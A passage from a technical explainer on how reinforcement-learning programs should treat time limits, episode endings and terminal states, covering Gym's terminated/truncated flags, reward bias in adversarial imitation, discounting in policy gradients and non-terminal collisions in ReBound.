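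In another example, a driver is stuck in a queue of cars, nine places from an exit. On each step she can stay in the queue, which moves her forward with probability 0.5, or overtake, which moves her forward with probability 0.8 and causes a crash with probability 0.1. With unlimited time, she should always stay in the queue, since she is then certain to reach the exit. If she always overtakes, she reaches it with probability (8/9)^9 ≈ 0.35. With nine steps left, her chances are 0.002 if she stays in the queue and 0.134 if she overtakes. A program with a clock learned to adapt to the remaining time, while one without it learned fixed patterns that differed between training runs.

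Pardo and colleagues also used a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Moves cost 1, staying put is free, and episodes last at most three steps. The three treatments of the limit led to three different policies:

- The program that treated the limit as an ending but had no clock always set off for the nearest goal, even if it was too far away. Its estimates for cells at distances 1 to 4 from the larger goal come to about 49, 31, 20 and 12. The correct value at distance 4 is 0, because three steps are not enough.
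- With a clock, the program went to the nearest goal if it had enough time and otherwise stayed put.
- With continued estimates at the cut-off, it always went for the most rewarding goal, which is best if there is no limit.

In a larger test, Pardo and colleagues trained simulated robots on 19 standard control tasks, with ten training runs each and a limit of 1,000 steps in all tasks but one. Adding the remaining time to the state improved performance on several tasks. Programs that weren't given the remaining time often failed badly without discounting, while with discounting they often kept up at first and then stopped improving. The researchers attribute this later stall to better robots falling less and therefore reaching the limit more often, which exposes the program to more conflicting targets.

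When the limit was 300 steps, the one-legged Hopper robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained a little extra distance, but the robot would fall if the run continued. With the second remedy, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, from training episodes of only 200 steps.

The second remedy also helped programs that store old experience and learn from it repeatedly. Earlier work had found that a large store can harm learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on a grid with a 200-step limit, then found that the size of the store hardly mattered once the program continued its estimates at cut-offs. As the policy changes, the program reaches the limit in different states, so old records of false endings become misleading.

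Bootstrapping at a time limit helps only if the value estimate for the last state is good. An agent that always starts in the same state and stops after 50 steps may collect no data about states it would reach later. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested the second remedy with a different learning algorithm and physics simulator, and averaged the results over ten runs. The improvement was largest for a simulated ant and a "half-cheetah", which reach the 1,000-step limit more easily than robots that often fall.

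They also varied the survival bonus, a constant reward for every step a two-legged walker stays upright, and compared the resulting policies without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best. With no bonus the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced on the spot. At their discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 5 adds up to a discounted total of 500 for a walker that never falls, which can outweigh the reward for moving forward.

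### One flag or two

Software made this mistake easy to make. Gym, OpenAI's widely used collection of test tasks, imposed time limits by default and reported both endings and cut-offs with a single flag, "done". When the flag was true, the training loop restarted the simulation and the learning rule set d = 1, but only the restart is correct after a cut-off.

In 2022, Gym's maintainers replaced the "done" flag with two flags, which its successor Gymnasium also uses. "Terminated" means the process has reached a terminal state of the task, and "truncated" means something outside the task, usually a time limit, has stopped the run. The loop restarts if either flag is true, but the learning rule sets d = 1 only for "terminated". If the time limit is part of the task and the state includes the remaining time, running out of time counts as "terminated".

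A program can still use the wrong value at a cut-off, where the target needs the value of the state in which the run stopped. This happens if the software restarts automatically and returns the first state of the next run instead. At a true ending, the same error is harmless because the factor 1 − d removes V(s′). White's formulation relies on this when it sends the agent straight back to the start.

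### Rewards for imitating an expert

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that particular reward formulas bias programs that imitate an expert towards long or short episodes. Tests by Freire and colleagues in 2020 also revealed this bias.

In the methods they studied, a classifier called the discriminator looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they come from the expert and not from the learner. The learner gets a higher reward for a higher D. Three formulas are common:

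| Reward | Possible signs | Reward at D = ½ | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | 0.69 | Long episodes |
| log D | Never positive | −0.69 | Short episodes |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Both | 0 | Short episodes early in training |

The third formula favours short episodes at first because the discriminator can easily recognise an untrained learner, so most rewards are negative. In all three cases, the reward after an episode ends is implicitly 0.

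Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first formula with a task in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. The best possible discriminator gives the move from 1 to 2 a D of ½, because that move makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the learner's, so its D is ⅔. The move back has D = 0, because the expert never makes it.

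The rewards are therefore 0.69 for each move from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the final move, and 0 for the move back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth

0.69 + 0.99·1.10 ≈ 1.78,

and the detour is worth

0.69 + 0 + 0.99²·0.69 + 0.99³·1.10 ≈ 2.44.

With these rewards, the learner does better by going round in a circle than by copying the expert exactly, unless γ is below about 0.73.

The second formula causes the opposite problem. Suppose an expert robot never falls, and the learner copies it so well that D = ½ on every step. The learner then gets −0.69 per step, for a discounted total of −69.3 at γ = 0.99. If it falls at once, the episode ends and it gets only log D for that one action. Falling is therefore better unless D for that action is below 2^−100.

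Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by learning a reward for the absorbing state as well. They add an input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and train the discriminator on the steps after the end for both the expert and the learner. If both finish, the discriminator can't distinguish their absorbing states, so D is about ½ there and each step after the end earns 0.69 under the first formula. With the other rewards unchanged, the expert's route is now worth 69.7 and the detour 69.0.

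If the expert never falls but the learner does, only the learner enters the absorbing state, so D is close to 0 there. After a fall, the learner receives almost no reward under the first formula and a large negative reward on every step under the second, so both formulas make staying upright more attractive.

The learned reward r in the absorbing state has the same effect as a terminal reward of γr/(1 − γ), similar to the one that cancels a constant shift in the rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried calculating this terminal reward directly, but learning was much less stable than when the program estimated the absorbing state's value by bootstrapping.

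### Discounted actions, undiscounted states

Policy-gradient methods change the parameters of a policy in the direction that increases its expected reward. For the discounted value, this direction is the expectation of

Σ_t γ^t · ∇log π(A_t | X_t) · Q(X_t, A_t).

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and Q(s, a) is the discounted value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Discounting therefore enters twice, since Q gives less weight to later rewards and the factor γ^t gives less weight to states that the process reaches later.

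Many programs omit the factor γ^t when they weight states, as Philip Thomas pointed out in 2014. If discounting represents a risk of stopping, γ^t is the probability that the process is still running at time t. These programs therefore include the risk of stopping when they compute the value of each action, but leave it out when they weight the states.

A practical reason for leaving the factor out is that it shrinks quickly. With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.007 at step 500, so a program that included it would learn almost nothing from the second half of a 1,000-step run.

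Dropping it can lead to the wrong policy, though. Suppose an agent says "yes" or "no" on each of two steps and can't tell the steps apart, so it says "yes" with the same probability x on both. Saying "yes" on the first step brings a reward of 1 on the second step. Saying "yes" on the second step costs 0.95 at once. With γ = 0.9, the three calculations are:

| Calculation | Effect of raising x |
|---|---|
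| Undiscounted total | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 |
| Discounted total | 0.9·1 − 0.9·0.95 = 0.045 |
| Common program, without γ^t | 0.9·1 − 0.95 = −0.05 |

Both totals are highest at x = 1, but the program lowers x until the agent always says "no", which is the worst policy by either measure. This happens because one parameter controls both steps. If the agent could tell the two steps apart, the missing factor would only change how quickly the program learns what to do on each.

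Chris Nota and Philip Thomas proved in 2020 that the direction these programs follow is not, in general, the gradient of any function, so the programs are not maximising some other measure of value in place of the discounted one. Nota and Thomas also constructed an example in which such a program converges to the worst possible policy under both the discounted and the undiscounted criterion.

### Collisions that do not end the drive

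Even a crash does not have to be treated as an ending. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained one-tenth-scale model cars to drive fast around a track. When a car hits the barrier, a fixed controller backs it away and driving resumes. Other programs of this kind commonly set d = 1 at a collision, as if the car could never drive again.

Honda and colleagues compare three targets for a move that causes a collision. Let m be the number of recovery steps and s″ the state in which driving resumes.

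- If the collision is an ending, the target is r.
- If the collision is a cut-off, the target is r + γV(s″), which ignores the time the recovery takes.
- In ReBound, the target is r + γ^(1+m)·V(s″), which counts that time.

The reward r already includes a penalty for the collision. Treating the collision as an ending adds a second, hidden penalty, equal to the discounted value of all the driving that follows. With γ = 0.99 and an average recovery of 38 steps, as in one of their simulations, the delay reduces the value of the later driving by 1 − 0.99^38, or about 32%, whereas treating the collision as an ending removes all of it. The hidden penalty is larger when the car recovers faster, because the later driving is discounted less.

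The table shows the average score and the share of test runs with a collision on three simulated tracks. One version also used reward centering, which is safe here because ReBound's task never ends.

| Treatment of a collision | Small indoor track | Moscow Raceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 52.9 (70%) | 136.3 (87%) | 161.9 (73%) |
| Instant recovery | 11.1 (100%) | 84.5 (100%) | 52.7 (100%) |
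| Recovery time counted | 47.4 (50%) | 130.6 (97%) | 83.9 (93%) |
| Recovery time counted, rewards centred | 139.7 (3%) | 234.8 (30%) | 220.7 (33%) |

Counting the recovery time gave better scores than ignoring it on all three tracks. But without reward centering, counting it did no better than treating collisions as endings. Reward centering removes a large common component from the values in an endless task, which can make learning unstable if it is left in.

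The programs with the hidden penalty still crashed often because the neural network smoothed out a steep drop in their values. The correct values fall almost to 0 just before a collision, where accuracy mattered most. When driving continues after a collision, the drop is only about a third, and the network can follow it more closely.

On a real car, ReBound scored an average of 68.3 over ten test runs, compared with 3.9 for the version that treated collisions as endings, but each result comes from a single training run. With another learning algorithm, ReBound raised the score on two simulated tracks and lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 on the third. Honda and colleagues also assume that the car can recover from every collision.

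### When zero causes trouble

An absorbing state with zero reward can make the "default representation" impossible to compute. *DROGO* (Tse and Machado, 2026) uses this matrix, which summarises the rewards along the way between any two states under a default policy. It is the inverse of E − P, where P contains the transition probabilities, E is a diagonal matrix with entries e^(−r(s)/κ), and κ > 0 sets the scale of the rewards.

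If a terminal state is absorbing and has zero reward, its entry in E and its probability of staying put are both 1. Its row of E − P is then all zeros, so the matrix has no inverse. To avoid this, Tse and Machado give terminal states a reward of −0.001 per step, but only when calculating the matrix. The task itself still ends with a reward of 0.

An earlier solution was to let terminal states lead to an extra absorbing state and leave that state out of the matrix. Tse and Machado found that this works less well for large κ. The matrix's leading eigenvector, which they use as a potential for reward shaping, is then no longer largest at the terminal state, so the shaping can guide the agent to the wrong place.

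Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, give terminal states no outgoing transitions at all. If every policy is proper, the inverses they need exist even without discounting. Their matrix has a row for each non-terminal state and a column for each terminal state. It is

(I − WQ)^−1·WR,

where Q and R are the blocks of the transition matrix from the theory of absorbing chains, and W is a diagonal matrix with the entries e^(r(s)/κ). If all rewards before the end were 0, W would be the identity and the result would be NR, the matrix of probabilities of ending in each absorbing state.

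If every step has the same negative reward, W multiplies by a constant γ. Each entry is then the expected value of γ^T, counting only paths that end in that entry's terminal state. For the man who walks between his home and a bar, with γ = 0.9, the entries from corner 1 are about 0.60 for home and 0.15 for the bar, compared with probabilities of ¾ and ¼. In the problems that Esterhuysen and Jonsson study, the agent is penalized for departing from a default policy, and this matrix gives the optimal values for any terminal rewards without further learning.

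A program may also need the terminal value of 0 but have no access to it. In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) train a network to estimate only the differences between the values of two states, because adding a constant to all values does not change which action is best. To update the difference between states s and u, the program needs the difference between the values of their successors. If s moves to s′ and u's successor is terminal, this difference is V(s′) − 0, which is the value of s′ itself, and the network does not estimate the values of single states.

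Höftmann and colleagues replace it with the estimated difference between s′ and u, plus the last reward after u. This is correct if the move from u to the ending is certain, because the last reward is then the whole value of u. With this change, their program performed about as well as a standard one on 49 Atari games.

The replacement is biased if the ending was only one of several possible outcomes. The machine that fails with probability 0.01 per step is worth 50.25 while it works, but its last payment is 1. Therefore, the formula underestimates V(s′) by 49.25 on the step when the machine fails.
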